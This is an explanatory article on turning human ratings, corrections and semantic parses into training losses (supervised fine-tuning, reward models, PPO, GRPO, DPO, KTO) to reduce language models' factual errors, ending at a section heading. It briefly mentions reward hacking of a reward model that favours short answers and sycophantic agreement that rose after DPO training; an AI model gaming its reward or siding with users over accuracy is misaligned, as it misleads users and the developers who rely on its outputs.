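# Human ratings and semantic parses as training signals for correcting language model errors

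## Factual errors, feedback formats and semantic parses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. People who use or test a model can help its developers correct it by rating an answer, marking the part that is wrong, writing what it should have been, or checking a semantic parse, which is a structured version of a sentence. Developers then train the model on these judgements. Whether the trained model makes fewer factual errors depends first on what information the judgements contain.

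### Where the errors come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each word from the words before it. It can then assign a probability to any piece of text and write new text by sampling from those probabilities. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on ratings, so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

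Pretraining rewards a good imitation of text, and a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on a model's errors by relating them to the task of classifying statements as valid or false. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting only statements to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, its own rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Where facts follow no pattern, as with the birthdays of obscure people, no classifier does well on cases it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no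 mistakes. Spelling does follow patterns, which models learn, so they state false birthdays in correctly spelled sentences.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by admitting that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a one-in-four chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

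### Factual precision

Suppose a model answers a question about Marie Curie with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics." The sentence contains four claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and the two prizes. Three are true, but the last is false because the 1911 prize was in Chemistry. Factual precision is the share of factual claims in a model's output that are true, which is 75% here.

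Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the measure an exact form. For an answer y and a source of knowledge C, such as Wikipedia,

precision(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y)

and a model's score is the average over all the prompts that it answers. Support from the source stands in for truth. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. A later open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps all three assumptions. The score also depends on how one cuts the sentence. Someone who counts "born in Warsaw in 1867" as a single claim gets 2/3 for the Curie answer, and someone who separates winning the 1903 prize from sharing it gets 4/5.

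A model can raise its precision by saying less, without knowing anything more. The Curie answer would score 100% without its last clause. So would "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", which is useless to a person who asked about her prizes, and an "I don't know" is not counted in the average. Reports of precision should therefore also give the number of claims the model makes per answer and how often it abstains.

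Min and colleagues reported abstention rate, claims per answer and factual precision for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT abstained on 0.5% of the prompts, made 26.3 claims per answer and had a precision of 42.5%. ChatGPT abstained on 14.2%, made 34.7 claims per answer and had a precision of 58.3%. These systems date from early 2023 and have long been superseded. Some of ChatGPT's lead presumably came from abstention. Yet PerplexityAI, which could search the web, made the most claims (40.8 per answer) and had the highest precision (71.5%), so higher precision does not require making fewer claims. Fine-tuning a model to raise its factual precision has no settled name; "precision tuning" is a plain label for it.

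### One wrong answer, seven kinds of feedback

The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) defines feedback as a function that takes a prompt and one or more outputs and returns something such as a number, a ranking, an edit or a comment. Simpler feedback is easier to collect and to train on, but it contains less information. The Curie answer could receive any of the following types of feedback.

| Format | Feedback on the Curie answer |
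|---|---|
| Thumbs | Thumbs-down |
| Star score | Three stars out of five |
| Choice between two answers | Preference for a rival answer: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" |
| Marked passage | Highlight on "1911 Nobel Prize in Physics", with the label "false" |
| Written correction | Last word changed from "Physics" to "Chemistry" |
| Follow-up message | "Wasn't the 1911 prize for chemistry?" |
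| Semantic parse | "False" as the verdict on won(Curie, Nobel_Physics, 1911) |

The first three are whole-answer ratings, which give one judgement for the entire answer. A trainer learns from the thumbs-down only that someone disliked the answer. The rating counts against the three true claims as well as the false one, and the user may have been objecting to the tone. Many products offer preset reasons after the click, and choosing "inaccurate" would narrow the complaint to the facts without locating the error. A user who did not know about the 1911 prize might well have clicked thumbs-up, giving a false approval, which is feedback that marks a wrong output as right. The opposite mistake, marking a right output as wrong, is a false complaint.

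Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, most commonly through thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. When they tested a prototype on 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether a thumb referred to the text just generated or to the whole feature. Few people give a thumb, even though it takes only one click. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted thumbs on about 200 of some 36,000 conversational turns, or 0.6%, among 372 developers at Google. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs data from Claude, the users who give thumbs are self-selected and may favour exchanges that went notably well or badly.

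Star ratings also let users indicate how good an answer is. A trainer might read three stars as "mostly right", which happens to suit a precision of 75%, but another user could give three stars to an answer that is flawless but dull. *Bridging the Gap* lists subjectivity, variance and difficulty separating outputs of similar quality among the weaknesses of numerical scores. Rating still takes one click, but users must also decide on a number, and one of Frik and colleagues' participants complained of "too many shades of gray".

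Raters can choose between two answers without sharing a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that researchers favour comparisons because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores. However, the trainer learns only which answer a rater preferred, not why. A rater who prefers the rival answer in the table may value its accuracy or its brevity, while one who chooses the original for its detail endorses its false claim along with the true ones.

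Most of the time spent on a comparison goes to reading. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to compare two summaries. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues measured 419 seconds for a pair of long answers that annotators had to judge against a source document.

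A marked passage is a form of claim-level feedback that shows the trainer where the error is. It does not show whether the year, the field or the entire award is wrong, and it supplies no replacement. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators highlighted about nine disliked passages for every liked one, so an unmarked claim about Warsaw may be true or may just not have been checked. A separate yes or no on each of the four claims would remove that doubt but require four checks. Marks also cannot show what an answer has left out. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) encountered this limit in *Correct Me If You Can*, where student translators marked errors in machine translations of TED talks.

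Marking passages adds little work once someone has read the answers. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, choosing between two answers, marking passages and ticking reasons took 455 seconds, 9% longer than only choosing. But different annotators hardly ever marked the same passages.

A correction shows both where the error is and what should replace it. Writing one takes more knowledge than marking an error, because the person must know that the prize was in Chemistry and not just suspect that Physics is wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues found that correcting a translated sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, annotators needed 182.5 seconds to write comments on a summary and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary, roughly three times as long as for a comparison. Some corrections take no extra effort, because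 people who work with writing and coding assistants edit the output anyway. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses logs of these edits as training data.

Edits are an unreliable guide to where the errors are, however. Kreutzer and colleagues' translators left 26% of sentences untouched when they could only mark them, but 0.3% when they could rewrite them, and many of the rewrites altered adequate text. The correctors also missed a real error, in which the translation system had changed the name of a program, cadnano, to "Caboano". If a trainer treats corrected text as verified, the model will learn such mistakes as facts.

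Follow-up messages are implicit feedback because the user gives no rating and the developer has to infer one from what the user says next. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) sorts these messages into five categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, asking for clarification, and praising the answer. The chemistry question in the table belongs to the third category. If a user only retypes the original question, the developer cannot tell whether the answer was wrong or the question was unclear.

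Feedback in users' ordinary replies takes them no extra effort, so it is more plentiful. Nam and colleagues detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs. They add that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is subtly incorrect. The developer also has to interpret the replies, which is not trivial. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), two of the researchers labelled the same conversations by detailed category, and their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many complaints are also personal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend used a model to screen negative replies, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. As an example of feedback that should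 not, they give a user who requests a pasta recipe and later wants it vegan.

The parse in the last row of the table breaks a claim into a relation, "won", and slots for the person, the prize and the year. A program can search a database for the matching record, find won(Curie, Nobel_Chemistry, 1911) and identify the slot that differs. The parse leaves out any information that has no slot. For example, won(Curie, Nobel_Physics, 1903) omits the fact that Curie shared that prize. People need training to read the notation, unless the system translates it back into ordinary words.

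Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much the extra information helps. They had a model insert one error into a sound answer, for instance by swapping a name for a related one, much as Physics replaced Chemistry above. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answer with one of three hints: that a problem existed, what the problem was, or how to fix it. Compared with no hint, these raised the share of repaired answers by about 3, 6 and 9 percentage points for Gemini, and by 10, 17 and 32 for Qwen. Since the first hint resembles a thumbs-down and the third a correction, the results suggest that richer feedback helps, especially for the weaker model. Gemini repaired 86% of the errors without a hint, so it had little room to improve. The hints were simulated by the model that had inserted the error, which makes them more reliable than feedback from real users. The experiment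 also tested only whether models could use hints to revise an answer, not whether they could learn from them through training.

### Semantic parses and their two uses

Semantic parsing, as Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019), in *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, define it, maps an utterance in ordinary language to a formal representation of its meaning. Often a computer can execute the result. Take the question "How many hotels are there in Paris?" In SQL, a common language for querying databases, its parse might read:

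`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM places WHERE type = 'hotel' AND town = 'Paris'`

The computer goes through a table of places, keeps the rows that meet both conditions and returns their number.

One use of parses is to have users check whether the system parsed their questions correctly. The simplest method is to check the result. In *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017) showed users what a query had returned and asked them to mark it right or wrong. When a user rejected a result, a paid worker wrote the correct SQL. But people usually ask a question because they do not know the answer. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) give the example of counting hotels in Paris. They found 951 in the map database OpenStreetMap, a number no user could confirm at a glance. If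 the parser had counted hostels instead, the number would have seemed just as plausible. A wrong query can also return the right result. If someone asks when Curie won the physics prize, a query for the year of her first prize will return the correct answer, 1903, because the physics prize was her first.

Lawrence and Riezler therefore let people check the parse itself. Their interface turned each query into short statements, such as that the town is Paris, with "Yes" and "No" buttons beside each. Users took 16.4 seconds per question on average, and every "No" pointed to a particular part of the query. *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (2020) also distinguishes judging a query's result from judging its parts, and expresses doubt that the effort of one can be fairly converted into the effort of the other.

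Labutov and colleagues let users reply in words, without needing to know SQL or the answer to their question. In their example, a user asks how many places Brad was employed before September 10th. The system restates its parse as a request to find Brad's employment before that date, and the user says yes but also asks for a count.

The other use starts with free text that the model has already written. A person or program parses the text so that someone can check its claims, as in the Curie parse. The output can also be plain language instead of logical notation. Min and colleagues broke text into short sentences with one piece of information each, such as "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics". This is claim extraction rather than semantic parsing, but it serves the same purpose. Their annotators then compared each sentence with Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

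The two uses require different knowledge. Only the user knows what they meant by the hotel question, and they can confirm the parse without knowing anything about Paris. Checking the claim about 1911 requires evidence about Marie Curie. Confirming a parse also doesn't catch errors in the data. If the database listed the 1911 prize under Physics, a user could approve a correct parse and still get a false answer.

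## How ratings and corrections become training targets

Developers fine-tune a model by reducing a loss, a formula whose value is high when the model's output is far from what they want. To train on a thumbs-down or a comment, they first have to convert it into a loss. Each conversion discards part of the feedback and relies on assumptions about the people who gave it.

All the losses below depend on the probability the model assigns to an answer. A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of an answer y to a question x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so the formulas use natural logarithms, which turn the products into sums.

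### Imitating approved answers

The simplest way to turn ratings into training targets is to fine-tune the model on only the answers that users approved. The loss for an answer y to a prompt x is −log π(y|x), so training raises the probability of every token in y. Developers use the same procedure, supervised fine-tuning, to train a model on examples written by people. When the model wrote the approved answers, researchers call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

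A thumbs-down removes the Curie answer from the training set. The model then gets no example of the three true claims and no sign that the fourth is false. Approving the answer by mistake does more damage, because the model learns to write "the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" just as it learns to write "born in Warsaw". An answer that a rater barely approved also counts as much as an excellent one.

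Developers can keep the rejected answers by putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each answer during training and supplying the "good" marker when people use the model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared this variant with direct preference optimisation, described below, on models of up to 30 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The variant did no better at any size and significantly worse from 13 billion parameters upwards.

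### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Suppose an annotator compares the Curie answer with its rival, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes", and chooses the rival. A developer can use many such choices to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a single number r. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

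P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the rival 2 and the original 1, it predicts that an annotator will choose the rival with probability 0.73. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the rival and 1.31 if the annotator chose the original.

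The formula assumes that all raters' choices reflect the same hidden score for each answer. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. A comparison therefore can't show whether either answer is accurate, because one wins and the other loses even if both are false or both are flawless. The strength of the preference is also hard to recover. If 73 out of 100 annotators preferred one answer, the formula would imply a gap of about 1, but with a single annotator per pair, we learn only which answer that person preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that pairwise comparison may hide the intensity of a preference.

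Star scores need a further conversion before this method can use them, which treats the answer with more stars as the preferred one. People do not necessarily choose the answer they rated higher when they compare two answers directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the order implied by people's ratings disagreed with their direct comparisons in 58% of cases.

Reward models also predict annotators' choices imperfectly. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, a standard reward model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 comparisons, picked the annotators' preferred summary 71.8% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so there may have been little more for the model to learn.

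In the next stage the developer applies reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. The second term is a penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 7.4 times as likely as it was (a log-ratio of 2) loses 0.2 from its reward. The average log-ratio over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, so researchers call this a KL penalty.

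*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. If annotators often preferred short answers, for instance, the reward model might give its highest scores to answers that contain almost no facts, and a language model that exploited this flaw would be reward hacking.

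The two dominant algorithms at this stage are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward before an answer is finished. GRPO has no critic, and instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If four answers about Curie score 1, 2, 2 and 3, training makes the answer that scored 3 more likely and the one that scored 1 less likely.

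### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train on the pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from the model that would maximise the penalised reward above, which has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the difference between two rewards matters. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), with y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one:

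L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred rival and −1 for the rejected Curie answer. The rival is now 7.4 times as likely as before, and the Curie answer about 0.37 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.554. The size of the next update is proportional to 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, so a pair changes the model less as the model gets better at ordering it.

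DPO discards the same information as a Bradley-Terry reward model, including the reason for the choice and whether either answer was good. It also learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO and GRPO use new ones generated during training, as *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) points out. If the model begins to make a new mistake during DPO training, none of the pairs will contain it.

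When annotators disagree, a wrong answer can remain the most likely one after training, even if most of them prefer the right one. Suppose that 60% prefer a Curie answer ending in "Chemistry" and 40% prefer one ending in "Physics". At a β of 0.1, minimising the DPO loss multiplies the model's original odds of Chemistry over Physics by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the original model wrote Physics 100 times as often as Chemistry, Physics would still be more likely after training. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved the general form of this result. A smaller β would make the majority's answer more likely but would also allow the model to drift further from the original.

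Another weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, although in the first case the preferred answer has become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. According to their analysis, the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more similar. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers largely prevented the harm. *DPO-Shift* (2025)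 observed displacement on test questions as well as on training data.

### KTO and unpaired thumbs

DPO needs two answers to the same question, but a user who clicks a thumb has usually seen only one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) requires only the label "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With r now standing for the log-ratio log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

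- λ_D (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for a desirable answer
- λ_U (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) for an undesirable answer

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current model and the original. With β = 0.1, weights λ = 1 and z₀ = 1, a thumbs-down on a Curie answer with a log-ratio of −1 gives a loss of 1 − σ(0.2), or 0.450. A thumbs-up on an answer with a log-ratio of +2 gives a loss of 1 − σ(0.1), or 0.475. If the model raises the probability of approved answers by diverging from the original on all inputs, z₀ also rises and cancels the gain.

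Measuring z₀ exactly would mean sampling many new answers, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each question in a small batch with the answer to the next one, so the Curie question might get an answer about hotels in Paris. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero, which takes little compute but gives a biased estimate.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of desirable answers is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, setting λ_U to 1 puts λ_D between 10 and 15. When they discarded 90% of the desirable answers from a dataset and adjusted the weights, Llama-7B still performed better than it did with DPO on the full data.

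KTO can also use other formats, but this has drawbacks. A developer can split a comparison into one desirable and one undesirable answer, but the winner may just have been less bad, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this split naive. Star scores need a cut-off between desirable and undesirable answers, and the Curie answer would fall exactly on a cut-off of three stars.

When an answer's log-ratio moves far from z₀ in either direction, the answer has almost no influence on training. This helps with mislabelled feedback. If one user approves the claim about the 1911 physics prize and many others reject it, training lowers the claim's probability and the approval soon loses its influence. But if most users wrongly rejected a correct answer, a lone expert's approval of it would lose its influence in the same way.

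Most of the benefits Ethayarajh and colleagues measured were outside factual knowledge. With the same starting model and comparisons, KTO reached 53.5% on a set of maths word problems and DPO reached 40.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, KTO scored 58.6%, DPO 58.2% and the starting model 57.2%. Researchers have since applied KTO to logs of real conversations.

### Turning comments into answers to imitate

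A comment such as "the 1911 prize was in Chemistry" tells the model what to change, but it is not an answer that the model can imitate. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* therefore adds a rewriting step:

1. A language model receives the question, the original answer and the comment, and writes several revised answers.
2. A language model picks the revision that best follows the comment.
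3. The developer fine-tunes the original model on that revision, with the same loss as for approved answers.

If a user edits the answer directly, the developer can skip the first two steps.

The study tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important flaw in each of 5,000 summaries written by text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model. The same model wrote five revisions of each summary, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each revision followed the annotator's comment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions judged best, and people ranked its summaries of 698 other posts against summaries by human writers.

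| Method | Share judged better than the human summary |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions | 31.3% |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the lead of revisions over human-written summaries could be due to chance. Comments and comparisons worked best together. When the model trained on revisions wrote 64 summaries and a reward model chose one, people preferred the chosen summary to the human-written one 50.8% of the time. This figure comes from a separate round of judging.

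These results show little about factual precision. People ranked the summaries by overall quality, and only 16% of the comments concerned accuracy, while 77% concerned missing content. The rewriting step was also unreliable. In a check on other posts, the chosen revision fixed the main flaw 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model revised without seeing a comment. Many training targets therefore probably kept the flaw the annotator described.

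The models in the study are now outdated. On a test of deleting specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. Much smaller models can now use such comments. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) rely on this ability in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They skip the rewrite and train the model towards the token probabilities it gives after seeing the user's follow-up message.

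Training a model to imitate a revision discards both the comment and the faulty answer. In the Curie sentence, training raises the probability of "Chemistry" as the last word, which takes some probability away from "Physics", but the loss does not identify "Physics" as the error that someone corrected.

### The credit problem

Suppose a model writes a longer biography of Curie with 19 true claims and one false one, and a reader who spots the error gives it a thumbs-down. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its 20 claims. A loss that lowers this sum acts on all 20 terms, because the thumbs-down doesn't identify the false claim. If the sum falls by 2 and the claims share the fall equally, each claim becomes about 10% less likely, and 95% of the total fall comes from true claims. Conversely, when an answer is preferred, any false claim in it becomes more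 likely along with the rest.

Large amounts of feedback can reduce the damage. Curie's birthplace will appear in both approved and rejected biographies, so the updates that raise and lower its probability should roughly cancel, while a recurring error should appear more often in the rejected ones. Averaging helps less with rare facts because they occur in only a few rated answers, and pretrained models are also most likely to get those facts wrong.

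The training algorithm can sometimes attribute a low score to a particular part of an answer. If PPO's critic predicts a lower reward once the model writes "Physics", the update will mainly affect that word. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same credit. Several newer methods divide an answer into parts. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) splits it into segments of fixed length or at points where the expected reward is likely to change, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward among sentences and then among tokens. These methods still have to infer where an error is from a score for the whole answer.

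*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of the missing information. It uses a program to label each sentence as true or false, then removes the false sentences of preferred answers and the true sentences of rejected answers from the DPO loss. By the same program's labels, 77.5% of the sentences Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote were correct after training with this mask, compared with 68.4% after training without it. On Min and colleagues' FActScore measure, the scores were 25.6% with the mask and 23.4% without it. The smaller gain is the safer estimate because FActScore played no part in the training.

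People can supply the location by marking passages. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, use such marks to train a separate reward model for each type of error. In ordinary reinforcement learning from ratings, the whole reward arrives at the last token of the answer. Their version gives token t the reward

r_t = Σ_k w_k R_k(segment ending at t) − β log(π_θ(token t)/π_ref(token t))

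where k runs over the types of error, such as false or irrelevant statements. R_k is zero unless a segment ends at that token, and w_k is a weight that the developer chooses. If each claim in the Curie answer were a segment, the factual reward might be +0.5 after each true claim and −0.5 after "the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics".

Wu and colleagues applied the factual reward to whole sentences because their annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one. The Curie answer is a single sentence, so it would get only one factual score. Scoring its parts separately requires claim extraction or a parse. With a parse, a "No" on one slot can count against only the tokens that filled that slot.

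Pairing the Curie answer with its one-word correction also isolates the error. Every token before the last word is identical, so those log-ratios cancel in the DPO loss and the update depends only on "Physics" and "Chemistry". But Razin and colleagues saw the preferred word lose probability in very similar single-word choices, so probability could shift to a third, equally wrong field.

### Who gave the feedback

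These losses average over only the feedback that a developer has collected, so they leave out users who stayed silent. Feedback from users is therefore self-selected. *WildFeedback* (2024), a dataset built from chat logs, probably over-represents complaints because the users in those logs commented more often when dissatisfied. Paid annotators avoid part of this problem because they judge everything they are given, but a small hired group may not share the users' knowledge or interests.

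The distortion can be large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system where 34% of answers were satisfactory according to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but 83% according to a corrected estimate from their own earlier publication. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users clicked about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. When they tested their method on simulated feedback, with GPT-4 scores as the truth, the plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the corrected average missed it by 4 to 13. The correction worked only with outside information about how often people click, and it recovers the average quality without showing which unrated answers were bad.

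KTO's weights do not solve this. They can give thumbs-up and thumbs-down equal influence overall, but if only annoyed users rate answers about Nobel prizes, every label on that subject will still be negative. Each method needs a somewhat different assumption to hold:

| Method | Assumption about the people who gave feedback |
|---|---|
| Imitating approved answers | Those who approve ask about the same subjects as other users and can spot errors there |
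| Reward model or DPO on comparisons | Those who choose have the same preferences as those who skip the comparison |
| KTO on thumbs | Silent users would have judged the same answer in the same proportions |
| Imitating revisions | Those who comment mention the errors that matter and know the right answer |
| Rewards for marked passages | Those who mark an answer have checked the parts they leave unmarked |

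Self-selection is probably less harmful for comparisons than for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because users have to click whichever answer they prefer. Careless clicks remain a problem. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently. It proposes showing them answers from two different models, estimating from their choices how attentive each user was, and using those estimates to filter the data.

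### Methods in current use

Most of these methods remain in use, often in combination. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of modern post-training. Imitation is usually the first stage. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) examines the still-open question of whether reinforcement learning improves on imitating a model's own successful answers. According to *Users as Annotators*, the major companies employ full-time annotators to supply comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production systems usually repeat the stages, because developers keep updating the comparisons and the reward models.

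DPO is common in openly documented models. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses it after supervised fine-tuning, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the same preference pairs. OpenAI offers DPO to customers, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini.

Developers often decide which answer in a pair is preferred in these datasets without asking a person to compare the two. Olmo 3's developers did this for 125,000 pairs, taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Leaving out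 human raters therefore does not guarantee that a model will favor accuracy over agreement.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is also still used, now with generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment of answers before scoring them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses one and cites evidence that such models judge unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. Its reward model was trained partly on votes from a public website where visitors compare chatbots, so some of the raters are again self-selected. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model to compare all pairs of sampled answers to a question and adds a bonus for good, concise answers. Such a bonus could raise factual precision just by reducing the number of claims.

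Some training runs now omit the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five such runs, although at least some of their rewards came from checks on completed tasks rather than ratings of answers.

*ToolRec* (2026) uses KTO to train assistants on phones and other devices to suggest queries, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factual.

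## What theory says ratings can teach about truth

Training on ratings can at best teach a model what the ratings contain, so even with a perfect algorithm and unlimited data, the model will learn the raters' mistakes. The damage depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their number.

### Complaints become less reliable as models improve

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 800 are true, so its factual precision is 80%. Raters judge each claim separately, miss 40% of the false ones and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. With these error rates, chosen only for illustration, the judgements come out as follows:

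| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| False claims | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| All claims | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

About 90.5% of the approved claims are true (760/840), and 75% of the rejected claims are false (120/160).

Now let the same raters judge a better model, with 950 true claims in every 1,000. They reject 5% of the true claims, which is 47.5, and 60% of the 50 false ones, which is 30. Only about 39% of the rejected claims are false (30/77.5). The raters are as careful as before, but there are fewer errors left to catch and more true claims to reject by mistake. In general,

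share of complaints that are right = (1 − p)c / ((1 − p)c + pf)

where p is the model's precision, c is the share of false claims that raters catch and f is the share of true claims that they reject. With these raters, most complaints are wrong once precision passes 92.3%, and at 99% only about 11% are right. To keep complaints 75% right at a precision of 95%, raters would have to cut f from 5% to about 1%.

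With the better model, a developer who lowers the probability of every rejected claim would therefore mostly be lowering the probability of true claims. A complaint is still evidence that a claim is false. A claim from the better model has a 5% chance of being false before anyone rates it, a 39% chance after one complaint, and an 88% chance after a second complaint from an independent rater. So the better the model, the stronger the case for checking a claim after a complaint instead of training on the complaint directly.

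### Errors that more data cannot remove

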